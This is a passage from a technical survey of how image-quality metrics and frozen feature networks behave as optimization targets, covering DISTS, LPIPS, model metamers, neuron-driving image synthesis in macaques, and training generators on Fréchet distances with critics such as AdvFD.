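Here $a_{l,p}$ and $a'_{l,p}$ are the scaled activations of the two images at position $p$ in layer $l$, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel by its own weight. Learning only the channel weights slightly improved agreement with human judgments. Fine-tuning the whole network on those judgments improved agreement further on the distortion types in the training set, but lowered it on the outputs of real image-processing systems.

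### Different images at zero distance

A loss that compares feature activations cannot distinguish different images with the same activations. For example, a metric that compares only the differences between neighbouring pixels does not change if every output pixel becomes brighter by the same amount. Classifiers also discard information when they set negative activations to zero and reduce resolution. When Johnson and colleagues reconstructed images from their features, the reconstructions from early layers looked identical to the originals, while those from higher layers preserved the content and layout but lost the colour, texture and exact shapes. An image can even match another's deep features and still be unrecognizable to people.

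Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed a metric called DISTS to rule out exact coincidences. It uses five layers of the classifier VGG-16 and adds the raw image as an extra layer. For each channel, it compares the means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ of the two images' activations:

$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1},\qquad s=\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2},\qquad D=1-\sum(\alpha\, l+\beta\, s)$$

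The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The sum runs over all channels, and its positive weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. $D$ is zero only if every $l$ and $s$ equals 1. In the raw-image layer, $s=1$ requires $2\sigma_{xy}=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$. The difference between the two images then has zero variance, so they differ by at most a constant in each colour channel. Because $l=1$ requires equal means, that constant is zero and the images are identical.

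DISTS is also meant to be insensitive to harmless changes, such as one patch of grass in place of another. Its use of channel means helps, because they do not depend on where features occur. Its weights were trained on pairs of crops from the same texture as well as on human ratings. In a test with ten participants, built by the same team, DISTS had a rank correlation of 0.91 with people's orderings of altered textures, compared with 0.39 for LPIPS.

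Even if $D$ is zero only when the output matches the target exactly, a visible flaw can raise it only slightly. In super-resolution, the network usually cannot reach zero because the small image lacks the necessary information, so what matters is how the metric ranks imperfect outputs. Squared pixel error is also zero only for an exact match, yet it still ranks grey above stripes.

### Eleven metrics as training targets

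In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (2020), the same four researchers tested 17 metrics as losses. They started from white noise or a heavily compressed photograph and adjusted the pixels to minimize each metric's distance from the original. Every final image scored much better than its starting image on the metric used to optimize it. DISTS and a few others recovered the original, but many metrics produced images that looked worse than the starting point. LPIPS recovered most of the structure but left visible artifacts. The researchers attribute the failures to many-to-one feature maps. Missing information cannot explain them, because the optimizer could always have reached the original.

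They then used eleven metrics to train networks for four tasks: removing noise, sharpening blurred photographs, enlarging images fourfold and compressing them. They first trained all 44 networks to minimize mean absolute pixel error, then continued training each on its assigned metric. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network scored better on its assigned metric than networks trained on the other metrics, so poor optimization is unlikely to explain poor pictures. Twenty-five people compared pairs of outputs, with the original shown beside them.

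For noise removal, people preferred the networks trained on mean absolute error and on MS-SSIM, an older metric that compares contrast and structure at several scales. In the other three tasks, they preferred the networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS. Many of the metrics did worse than mean absolute error, and MS-SSIM was not significantly better in any task.

These results differed sharply from how well the metrics predicted human ratings. On TID2013, a standard collection of 3,000 distorted images with human ratings, VSI had the highest rank correlation with those ratings of the ten metrics the researchers tested, at 0.889, and LPIPS had the second lowest, at 0.670. As a loss for sharpening, however, VSI produced severe ringing (false edges beside the real ones).

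On the newly optimized images, VSI agreed with only 47% to 58% of people's choices, depending on the task, and LPIPS with 66% to 83%. Predicting ratings for such images was therefore much closer to what training required. Some of the agreement arises because a metric tends to give higher scores to the network trained on it, which helps LPIPS whenever people also prefer that network. But only 10 of the 55 possible pairings for each task include the network trained on the metric being tested.

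### Why a good predictor can be a poor loss

A metric that ignores brightness could correctly rank every image in a collection of only blurred and noisy photographs, yet a network trained on it could darken its outputs without increasing its loss. Real collections are more varied, but TID2013 covers just 24 types of distortion, and an optimizer can produce others. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, optimizing for GMSD, which compares only the strength of local gradients, produced dark images. Optimizing for MAD, which summarizes textures with a few statistics, left white dots.

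A metric that predicts ratings poorly can also be a good loss. If it misjudges compression artifacts relative to blur, its correlation with ratings falls, but this doesn't harm the training of a network that never produces compression artifacts. The loss only has to favour better-looking images among those the network can produce, and its gradient has to lead towards them. Which errors matter depends on the task. Training with LPIPS or DISTS sometimes left noise in smooth areas, apparently because the noise resembled texture. The same tolerance for fine detail was useful in super-resolution, where the network has to invent plausible texture.

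### Six feature networks in super-resolution

In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the features and kept the rest of the loss as similar as possible. They built six metrics on the DISTS formula, each using a different frozen network, or backbone, to supply the features. One backbone was a VGG-16 with random weights. For the other five metrics, they fitted the channel weights to human ratings.

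The super-resolution network SwinIR was trained on pixel error for 100,000 steps, then for 400,000 more on the perceptual loss, with or without pixel error and a discriminator. For each metric, the table compares two averages: its rank correlation with human ratings on four collections, and the quality score of the images it helped to produce.

| Backbone | Correlation with ratings | Perceptual loss only | With pixel error | With discriminator | With both |
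|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 | 58.83 | 61.80 | 62.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 | 56.73 | 62.12 | 62.53 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 | 59.16 | 61.64 | 61.11 |
| Swin-T | 0.750 | 57.85 | 55.10 | 61.87 | 62.05 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.701 | 42.04 | 52.86 | 61.99 | 60.79 |
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 57.99 | 57.91 | 55.71 | 57.86 |

Pixel error alone gave a score of 51.98, and the original photographs scored 64.36. With only a perceptual loss, the random network was the second-best training target despite being the worst predictor of ratings, while CLIP-ViT did much worse than pixel error. Across the six backbones, the rank correlation between predicting ratings and producing good images is 0.2. Six cases are too few to rule out a relationship, and the trained VGG-16 was best at both.

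Random features may work because even random filters respond to edges and fine texture, so matching their statistics discourages blur. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that synthesized convincing textures using a single layer with enough random filters.

Pixel error raised CLIP-ViT's score by almost 11 points, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe its contribution as marginal. The discriminator had a larger effect and brought all five trained backbones to within half a point of one another, but the random network's score fell from 57.99 to 55.71. Training the features therefore still mattered, although the choice among the five trained networks made little difference.

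The quality scores came from four learned metrics that rate an image without a reference, not from people, and the scores sometimes differed widely between metrics. When the loss combined CLIP-ViT features with pixel error, the images scored 66.11 on LIQE, close to the originals' 67.50, but 38.67 on MANIQA, where the originals scored 61.78. Like CLIP, LIQE relies on matching images with language, so it may share some of CLIP's errors. On DeQA, both VGG-16 versions scored about 64 without a discriminator, less than a point below the originals, even though the published examples have visible checkerboard patterns. Random features scored higher than ResNet-50 on all four metrics, but human viewers could still prefer the ResNet-50 images.

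Discriminators showed the opposite mismatch, since they improved training but learned features that predicted ratings poorly. Frozen ResNet-50 features from an image classifier had an average rank correlation of 0.810 with the ratings. Features from a ResNet-50 trained as a discriminator had a correlation of 0.662, no better than the 0.667 for random weights.

### Retraining the detector during optimization

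A discriminator keeps learning as the generator changes. Chen, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptually Optimizing Deep Image Compression*, show how much such retraining can matter even when the target stays the same. They wanted to train an image compressor on VMAF, Netflix's quality score, but VMAF has no usable gradient. So they trained a small network to imitate VMAF, froze it and optimized the compressor against it. For one resulting image, the small network predicted a VMAF score of 97.74, but the real score was 5.35.

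The team then alternated between training the compressor and retraining the imitation on the compressor's latest outputs, labelled with their true VMAF scores. The two scores soon agreed closely. This remedy works because a computer can calculate VMAF for every new batch, whereas collecting human ratings at every step would be impractical. It also corrects only the imitation, so any errors in VMAF itself remain. (Other losses compare whole sets of generated and real images, and some of these also adapt during training.)

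### Holograms and a loss with twelve weights

Holographic displays shape laser light with a panel of adjustable pixels, and interference in the light adds grainy speckle to the picture. An optimizer can set about two million pixel values for each colour to make the simulated picture match a reference. CVVDP, a metric based on models of human contrast and colour vision, predicts how different two pictures will look. If two pictures differ by one unit on its scale, 75% of people would choose the better one.

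*HoOPOE* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows a hologram optimized on CVVDP that scores more than one unit higher on that metric than a visibly better hologram. This means CVVDP predicts that over three quarters of people would choose the worse picture. The researchers judged this example themselves, and their formal user study did not include holograms optimized on CVVDP. Different starting points led to different holograms with similarly low losses, so they do not think the optimizer was mainly getting stuck. They think it found pictures whose quality CVVDP systematically mispredicts.

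Chen, Peng and colleagues' own loss, also called HoOPOE, divides each picture into three colour channels and four levels of detail, then adds up the squared errors with a separate weight for each of the 12 combinations. A search algorithm chose the weights by proposing a set, running a complete hologram optimization with it and scoring the result with CVVDP, 1,300 times in total. CVVDP had failed as a direct loss, and the researchers think it was useful here because the search adjusted only 12 values instead of millions. The search also used CVVDP's scores without its gradient, which could also explain the difference, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

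Three further weights set the importance of errors that change at different speeds, and people chose these weights in a knockout tournament among 50 settings. In the main study, 12 participants compared simulated holograms on an ordinary screen, and the analysis excluded one participant as an outlier. Participants preferred HoOPOE to the next best loss 68% of the time on average. HoOPOE was the only loss used to optimize all eight frames of each video together, which may have helped it, but it also won a separate study of single frames with 18 participants. Adding more detail about human vision to the loss, including the way strong patterns hide weaker ones, made the holograms worse.

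## Tests of optimized images on human viewers and recorded neurons

To test how closely a network's features match those of human or animal vision, researchers can optimize an image on the network and show it to a person or to a monkey with electrodes in its visual cortex. If the image has the intended effect on the viewer too, it probably relies on something the network and the viewer share. If it has no effect but ordinary photographs do, the optimizer has probably used a peculiarity of the network. People and animals also provide a more independent test than a second network would.

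### Images that match inside a network

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look or sound the same to an observer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created the equivalent for single layers of artificial networks. They started from white noise and adjusted its pixels to minimize the difference between the chosen layer's activations for that image and for a photograph. Later layers depend only on the chosen layer, so when its activations match, theirs do too, and the network gives both images the same class. Activations in earlier layers can still differ. The researchers used no prior because one could make the image recognizable regardless of what the network had learned.

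In the main experiment, 22 people sorted photographs and metamers from five standard classifiers into 16 categories. Early-layer metamers looked much like the original photographs, but most late-layer metamers looked like noise. People's accuracy fell with layer depth and ended near chance, although the networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. The metamers' activations typically had correlations close to 1 with their targets, so poor optimization does not explain people's failure to recognize them. Results were similar for networks trained on larger datasets, networks trained without labels, and networks trained to rely less on texture. They were also similar for two speech-recognition networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise to listeners.

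Four of the five classifiers ranked among the top 11 on a benchmark for predicting neural responses in primates. Across 26 vision models, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's score on this benchmark and how well people recognized its metamers. Similarly, how well an image-quality metric predicted ratings did not reliably indicate how well it worked as a loss.

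Other networks usually failed to recognize late-layer metamers as well. Across 219 layers of various models, the metamers that people recognized were largely the ones that other networks recognized. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from quirks of individual networks. A second network can catch many failures before a test on people, but it cannot replace that test, because it may also recognize images that people find hard to read, as GPT-5 did with many of the pictures made from Gemma.

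If the peculiarities differ between networks, matching several networks at once should suppress them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, optimizing images for 40,000 steps and switching to a different network every 10 steps. Late-layer metamers were recognizable when made with four convolutional networks, but not with a single network. Metamers made with four vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, were not recognizable. Robust transformers produced natural-looking images that were still hard to recognize. The recognition scores came from other networks, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would help people recognize the images.

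### What robust training changed

Feather and colleagues also made metamers from five robust classifiers. In every case, people recognized these metamers significantly better than those from ordinary classifiers, but still worse than photographs. Training on random changes of the same size did not produce this improvement. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search also helped, though less than robust training.

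More robust models did not reliably produce more recognizable images. Among 25 robustly trained models, the rank correlation between robustness and recognizability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the one that smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution had much more recognizable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. This is possible because a network's output can stay the same under small changes to an image and also be the same for a photograph and a field of noise.

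Reznik, Sipper and Lapid (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four newer robust classifiers on images optimized to make pairs of other models disagree. Sixty people chose between two categories for each image. All four classifiers predicted participants' answers better than chance but less accurately than the majority vote of the other participants. So did 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. The comparison with other participants matters because optimized images can be ambiguous, and a classifier should not have to predict people better than they predict one another.

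### Small changes that alter what people report

Metamers are different images that produce the same activations in a network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, instead looked for small changes to a photograph that would change the network's classification, and tested whether people's classifications changed too. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 and three robust versions.

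They measured the size of a change by its Euclidean length over all 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of up to 30 do not affect which object people see. Spread evenly, a change of 30 is still visible, since it shifts each value by $30/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.077$, or about 20 of 255 brightness steps.

In an online experiment, 119 people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. Changes of length 30 computed from the ordinary network had little effect on their answers. With the most effective robust network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the optimizer aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same length limit, had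 no measurable effect.

Gaziv and colleagues had trained this network against changes of up to length 3. Training at 1 or 10 instead made the changes less effective on people, though training at 10 weakened targeted changes only slightly. Srinivas and colleagues' measurements also favoured an intermediate level of robustness. The effect transferred only partly to people, who needed changes about twice as large as a separately trained robust network did for the same disruption.

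The disruption was about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so short viewing times do not seem to explain the effect. A more serious limitation is that people had to choose from nine answers and could not reply that a picture looked like a damaged dog or like nothing. With only those choices, a few cat-like details can be enough to make "cat" the best answer. When the search started from noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70% of the time, even though the images for some targets were often unconvincing.

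If optimization adds the features of a cat to an image of a dog, "cat" may be a reasonable description of the new image, so these results do not necessarily show that people made mistakes. For anyone using a detector as a target, this is a success, because following the robust network's gradient produced features that people also use.

Such changes can also make a picture clearer. *L-WISE* (2024) taught people unfamiliar image categories, using a robust network to strengthen the features of the correct category in the training images. On a later test, these learners beat chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than a control group's. The method also showed easier images first, so the enhancement may account for only part of the gain.

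### Driving neurons through a model

Behaviour shows only the final answer, whereas electrodes can test whether an image affects a particular part of the visual system. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), targeted V4, an area halfway along the macaque's object-recognition pathway. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, describes the general procedure. Researchers fit a network model to a neuron's responses to natural images, optimize new images on the model, and show them to the animal. The 2019 images drove the targeted sites to unusually high activity. (A site is an electrode position, which may pick up several neurons.)

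A later analysis of the V4 recordings found a much looser match between predicted and measured responses than the review describes. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, used data from 232 sites in three macaques and kept only sites with consistent responses. They fitted models to the sites' responses to pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. With a ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was above 0.6 at 85% of sites for new pictures of this kind, but at only 38% of sites for the optimized images. Most of the robust versions of the network predicted responses to the optimized images better than the ordinary version did, and an intermediate level of robust training again worked best.

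The low correlation shows that a model's accuracy on natural images overstates how well it predicts a neuron's responses to optimized images. The images may still have driven the neurons strongly, because a model can correctly predict that every optimized image will produce a strong response but rank those images badly.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, attempted a harder task in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway. They tried to raise the activity of chosen sites without changing the activity of neighbouring ones. On the first day, they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs, typically from about ten sites. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to these responses and used its gradients to alter new photographs. On the second day,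 they showed the monkey the original and altered versions.

In one experiment, 50 unaltered photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second at the target site, and the altered versions averaged 514. Responses at the non-target sites mostly changed little. In four experiments that targeted combinations of sites, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations of the normal response, about 2.5 times the side effects. The model had predicted larger effects and fewer side effects.

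Gaziv and colleagues used a simulation to test how much of this gap could come from small fitting errors. They replaced the monkey's neurons with units sampled from their own network model and repeated the fitting. The network was now a perfect model of the simulated brain, except for the fitted connection to the recorded units. Even with as many fitting images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended effect to side effects was five times lower than predicted. An optimizer can therefore exploit errors in a model's final, linear step even when the features it receives are right.

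The experiments included three monkeys and only sites with reliable responses. In three of the four experiments on combinations, the researchers also mostly chose targets that the model predicted would be easiest to reach. The averages may therefore be higher than the method would achieve for a random set of neurons.

Similar tests in mice suggest that models can also find image changes that have little effect on a neuron's response. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers synthesized varied images meant to keep a neuron's response high. As controls, they altered the neuron's most exciting image in random directions, keeping the results closer to the original than any of the varied images were. These controls produced only 55% of the varied images' response, so similarity to the most exciting image alone does not explain why the varied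 images worked.

### Letting the neuron score the images

Scoring images by a neuron's recorded firing avoids the errors of a model of that neuron. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) did this in macaque IT cortex in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*. They couldn't differentiate through a living neuron, so they used an evolutionary search, which needs only the scores. A pretrained generator turned codes of 4,096 numbers into images. In each round, they showed 40 images for 100 milliseconds each and ranked the codes by the neuron's firing. The search kept the best 10 codes and produced 30 new ones by mutation and recombination, for up to 250 rounds.

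The response to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys. The average increase per animal ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second. Responses to a fixed set of reference images, shown between the synthetic ones, stayed roughly stable or fell slightly, so a general rise in the neurons' activity does not explain the increase. The strongest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the strongest response to a natural one in 25 experiments, and the synthetic image produced the stronger response in 24 of them.

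Picking the highest of many noisy responses would exaggerate such an advantage, so the team retested one neuron two days later with the best generated images and 2,550 natural images. Generated images from late rounds still produced stronger responses than those from early rounds. This neuron preferred photographs of monkeys. On three different days, the search for this neuron ended with a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots.

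Many of the evolved images did not look like any identifiable object, but they still helped predict responses to photographs. Ponce and colleagues used AlexNet's features to find photographs similar to a neuron's evolved image, and these produced stronger responses than dissimilar ones. An optimized image can therefore look unnatural even when the scorer is a real neuron and the search has found more than noise. The evolved images could also drive neurons more strongly than images optimized on network models of those neurons, which fits the evidence that optimizers partly exploit such models' errors.

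### The same response from different pictures

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, repeated this kind of search with two generators at once. One tends to produce textures without clear objects, and the other, BigGAN, produces realistic pictures of objects. The same site scored both sets of images in the same session. The main comparison covered 154 sessions in two monkeys and counted a search as successful if it significantly raised the firing rate:

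| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (first cortical stage) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In posterior IT, the two generators also reached almost the same firing rate when both searches succeeded. For one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird-like creature on grass. The site responded about equally to both, possibly because the bird's neck had a similar curved edge, in which case the rest of the bird came from the object generator and did not reflect what the site responds to.

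Wang and Ponce think that such pairs share local features. Their measurements support this only weakly, because the average similarity was 0.414 for two images from the same site and 0.397 for two from different sites. Whether or not the pairs share features, a strong response to an image in a real brain does not establish what the image shows.

It also seems possible to change neurons' responses strongly while barely changing what a viewer sees. In the 2025 experiments on IT cortex, the altered photographs pushed some sites well beyond their normal range, yet Gaziv and colleagues could barely see the changes. They did not test what the monkeys perceived. They recorded about ten sites in an area with roughly 10 million neurons, so the rest of the population may have continued to represent the original object.

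## Training image generators to match feature statistics

A generator that makes new images has no reference images for a perceptual loss to compare them with, but researchers can train it to minimize FID instead. For years, they used FID almost only to evaluate generators. Training on it shows how far FID can improve before it stops matching people's judgments of the images.

### The Fréchet distance

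Take a frozen network and record its features for many real images and many generated ones. Let $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ be the mean and covariance of the features for the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ those for the generated images. The Fréchet distance is

$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term compares how strongly each feature responds on average. The second compares how much the features vary and which of them vary together ($\mathrm{Tr}$ sums a matrix's diagonal entries). For a single feature, the distance is $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. If the feature has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on photographs, but 0.8 and 0.4 on generated images, the distance is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. FID is the Fréchet distance for 2,048 features near the end of the Inception network.

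The distance is zero whenever the means and covariances match, even if the distributions differ. For example, a feature that equals 0 in half the images and 2 in the rest has the same mean and standard deviation as a normally distributed feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

### Better FID without better images

Researchers found ways to exploit FID well before training on it became practical. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022), Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues adjusted random noise until each image had nearly the same Inception features as some photograph. The images still looked like noise, but their FID against ImageNet was 1.05. The researchers also made invisible changes to real photographs, which raised the FID from 0 to about 7,900.

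Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, started with 4,096 copies of one image. They altered the copies invisibly to bring the mean and covariance of their features closer to those of real images. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, even though the set still had no visible variety. Their own metric compares the full distribution of the features along many random directions, so matching means and covariances is not enough to make it zero. It fell less, to 31.1% of its starting value, which suggests that a better formula helps but cannot fully compensate for features that are easy to manipulate.

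Choosing among finished images can be enough to lower FID. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, generated 250,000 faces and optimized the probability of drawing each one so that a sample of 50,000 would have a low FID. This cut FID from 5.30 to 1.78 without changing any of the images, and the favoured faces had visible flaws about as often as the others. ImageNet has no class for faces, so Inception's features respond to things such as seat belts and bow ties, and the selection mainly matched how often those appeared in the real images.

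The same researchers checked the gain with held-out networks. The Fréchet distance fell by 37.0% when measured with a ResNet-50 trained on the same ImageNet classes, by 12.7% with SwAV, which was trained without class labels, and by only 4.3% with CLIP. Someone who checked only the ResNet-50 might have concluded that much of the improvement was real. A held-out network should therefore differ from the network used for optimization in its training data and task as well as its architecture.

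### How FD-loss made the distance trainable

FID is usually computed from 50,000 generated images. A training batch of 1,024 can vary in at most 1,023 of the 2,048 feature directions, so even a batch of real photographs would seem far from the full collection. Computing gradients through 50,000 images at every step would avoid this but require far too much computation.

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, made the matrix calculation much faster and trained on batches of 128. Adding FID to the loss of a GAN called SNGAN lowered its FID on small photographs from 21.8 to 11.5. When they trained another GAN, BigGAN, on FID alone, it added a beak to a bird that lacked one and a head to a headless dog, but some versions of the dog got two heads. The second head may appear because the first term of the formula depends only on the average number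 of heads, not on how they are distributed among the dogs.

They also saw an early sign that a discriminator protects against exploitation. A different type of generator, trained on FID and a likelihood loss, produced unrealistic artifacts. SNGAN produced them only after the researchers removed its discriminator at 1,000 steps. They suspect the discriminator had learned to detect and penalize such artifacts.

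Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved the problem of batch size with a method called FD-loss. It calculates the distance from many recent images but sends gradients only through the current batch. One version keeps the features of, say, the last 50,000 generated images in a queue and treats the older ones as constants. The other stores running averages of the features and of their products:

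$$\mu_g \leftarrow \beta\mu_g+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad M_g \leftarrow \beta M_g+(1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}},\qquad \Sigma_g=M_g-\mu_g\mu_g^{\top}$$

$M_{\text{batch}}$ is the average over the batch of each feature vector times its transpose. With $\beta=0.999$, a batch's influence halves about every 700 steps.

The method starts from a generator that has already finished ordinary training. The smallest version of pMF, which makes an image in a single step, started with an FID of 3.31. Training it on the statistics of each batch of 1,024 alone worsened the FID to 3.84. Using a queue of 50,000 improved it to 0.89, and using running averages improved it to 0.81. The largest pMF reached 0.72.

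FD-loss can also convert a multi-step generator into a one-step generator. JiT-L normally runs its network 200 times per image and has an FID of 2.59. With a single step, it produces formless images with an FID of 291.59, but training with FD-loss lowers this to 0.77. The training doesn't require a discriminator, a slower generator to imitate, or real images, because it uses the stored means and covariances of the real images' features.

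Classifier guidance improved realism but reduced variety, whereas FD-loss can increase variety. After the largest pMF trained on three feature networks at once, its recall rose from 0.59 to 0.68 and its precision fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The covariance term in FD-loss penalizes a generator for producing images that are too alike, which a reward on single images cannot do.

### Better than real photographs, according to FID

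FID on ImageNet compares the means and covariances of generated images' features with those of the training photographs, and a lower FID means a closer match. The 50,000 validation photographs have an FID of 1.68. The new generators score lower, so they match the training set more closely than other real photographs do. In a study by Yang and colleagues, 17 participants compared grids of nine images and cast 2,929 votes. They preferred the generators trained with FD-loss to the original versions, but they still chose real photographs more often than images from the best generator tested. A generator can match the training set's statistics this closely and still draw things wrongly.

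To reduce the dependence on Inception, Yang and colleagues measure the distance in six networks. For each network $i$, they divide the generated images' distance from the training set by the validation photographs' distance, then average the six ratios:

$$\mathrm{FDr}^6=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated},\text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation},\text{training})}$$

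Real validation photographs score exactly 1. The division is necessary because raw distances differ greatly between networks. The six networks are Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, CLIP, MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images) and SigLIP2 (trained, like CLIP, to match images with text).

The next table shows how the smallest pMF changed when the researchers trained it using different frozen networks. None of these runs used CLIP for training, so the CLIP ratio is a held-out measure.

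| Networks in the loss | FID | CLIP ratio | Six-network ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2 and Inception | 0.89 | 13.75 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on MAE or SigLIP2 alone made FID much worse than it was at the start. Yet Yang and colleagues judged that these generators drew objects with better structure than the one with an FID of 0.81. They relied on their own inspection because the human study included only generators trained on the three-network combination. CLIP's ratio supports their judgment, although SigLIP2 may share some of CLIP's errors.

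The six-network ratio has two weaknesses. Networks with large ratios dominate the average, and SigLIP2 and CLIP account for about two thirds of the original generator's average of 13.70. The ratio also stops being a held-out measure once some of the six networks are in the loss. The largest pMF, trained with three of them in the loss, has a six-network ratio of 1.89, which looks close to the value for real photographs. But that average includes a ratio of 0.35 in MAE, one of the three training networks, and 5.77 in CLIP, which was held out. Yang and colleagues present the ratio as a more robust automatic metric, not as a replacement for human evaluation.

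In a stress test, they also optimized Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. The resulting FID of 2.09 was still better than the original generator's 3.31, but the images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts, and the six-network ratio rose to 50.66.

### Fréchet hacking

*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term Fréchet hacking for cases where the optimized distance keeps falling while the images, or distances in other networks, stop improving or get worse. The simplest demonstration leaves the smallest pMF model unchanged and learns one noise pattern to add to every image it generates. Adding the noise lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but made the images visibly worse. The noise probably lowers FID by shifting the features of all the images in a similar direction, which offsets part of the existing difference between the mean features of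 generated and real images.

Ordinary training can also improve the ratio for the features it uses while worsening the ratio for others. Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B, a smaller relative of JiT-L, on Inception features alone. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4%, while the ratio for CLIP features, which training did not use, worsened by 8.5%.

Their remedy adds an adaptive critic to the three frozen networks. The critic begins as a copy of Inception and keeps training. Training has two kinds of step. In one, the generator changes to reduce the Fréchet distances in all four networks. In the other, the generator stays fixed and the critic changes to increase the distance between its features for real and generated images, so it can learn to respond to new artifacts. The critic produces a feature vector for each image, and the Fréchet formula compares the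 vectors for real images with those for generated ones, unlike an ordinary GAN discriminator, which gives each image a single score.

### Why the critic needs whitening

Without a further constraint, the critic could increase the distance by scaling up its features, even if it found no new difference between the images. Multiplying all the features by $c$ multiplies the means by $c$ and the covariances by $c^2$, so the Fréchet distance grows by a factor of $c^2$.

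Whitening prevents this by subtracting the mean of the real features and rescaling by their covariance:

$$\bar\psi(x)=(\psi(x)-\mu_r)\,\Sigma_r^{-1/2}$$

Here $\psi(x)$ is the critic's feature vector, written as a row. Multiplying it by $c$ now has no effect:

$$(c\,\psi(x)-c\,\mu_r)\,(c^2\Sigma_r)^{-1/2}=(\psi(x)-\mu_r)\,\Sigma_r^{-1/2}$$

After whitening, the real features always have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. If $\bar\mu_g$ is the mean of the whitened generated features and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of their covariance (the variances along its main axes), the distance becomes

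$$\|\bar\mu_g\|^2+\sum_i\left(\sqrt{\lambda_i}-1\right)^2.$$

The critic can increase this only by finding features whose mean or spread differs between generated and real images, relative to how much those features vary across real images. In practice the cancellation is approximate, because the method adds a small constant to the covariance to avoid dividing by nearly zero, and because it estimates the real statistics with running averages that lag as the critic changes.

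Removing whitening from JiT-B's training let the critic's features grow by several orders of magnitude. FID rose from 0.79 to 10.69, and the six-network ratio rose from 3.92 to 58.50.

### Gains on held-out networks

Gao and colleagues averaged the ratios for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, none of which they used in training. Both methods in the table train with the same three frozen networks, and AdvFD adds the critic.

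| Generator | FID, FD-loss | FID, AdvFD | Held-out ratio, FD-loss | Held-out ratio, AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
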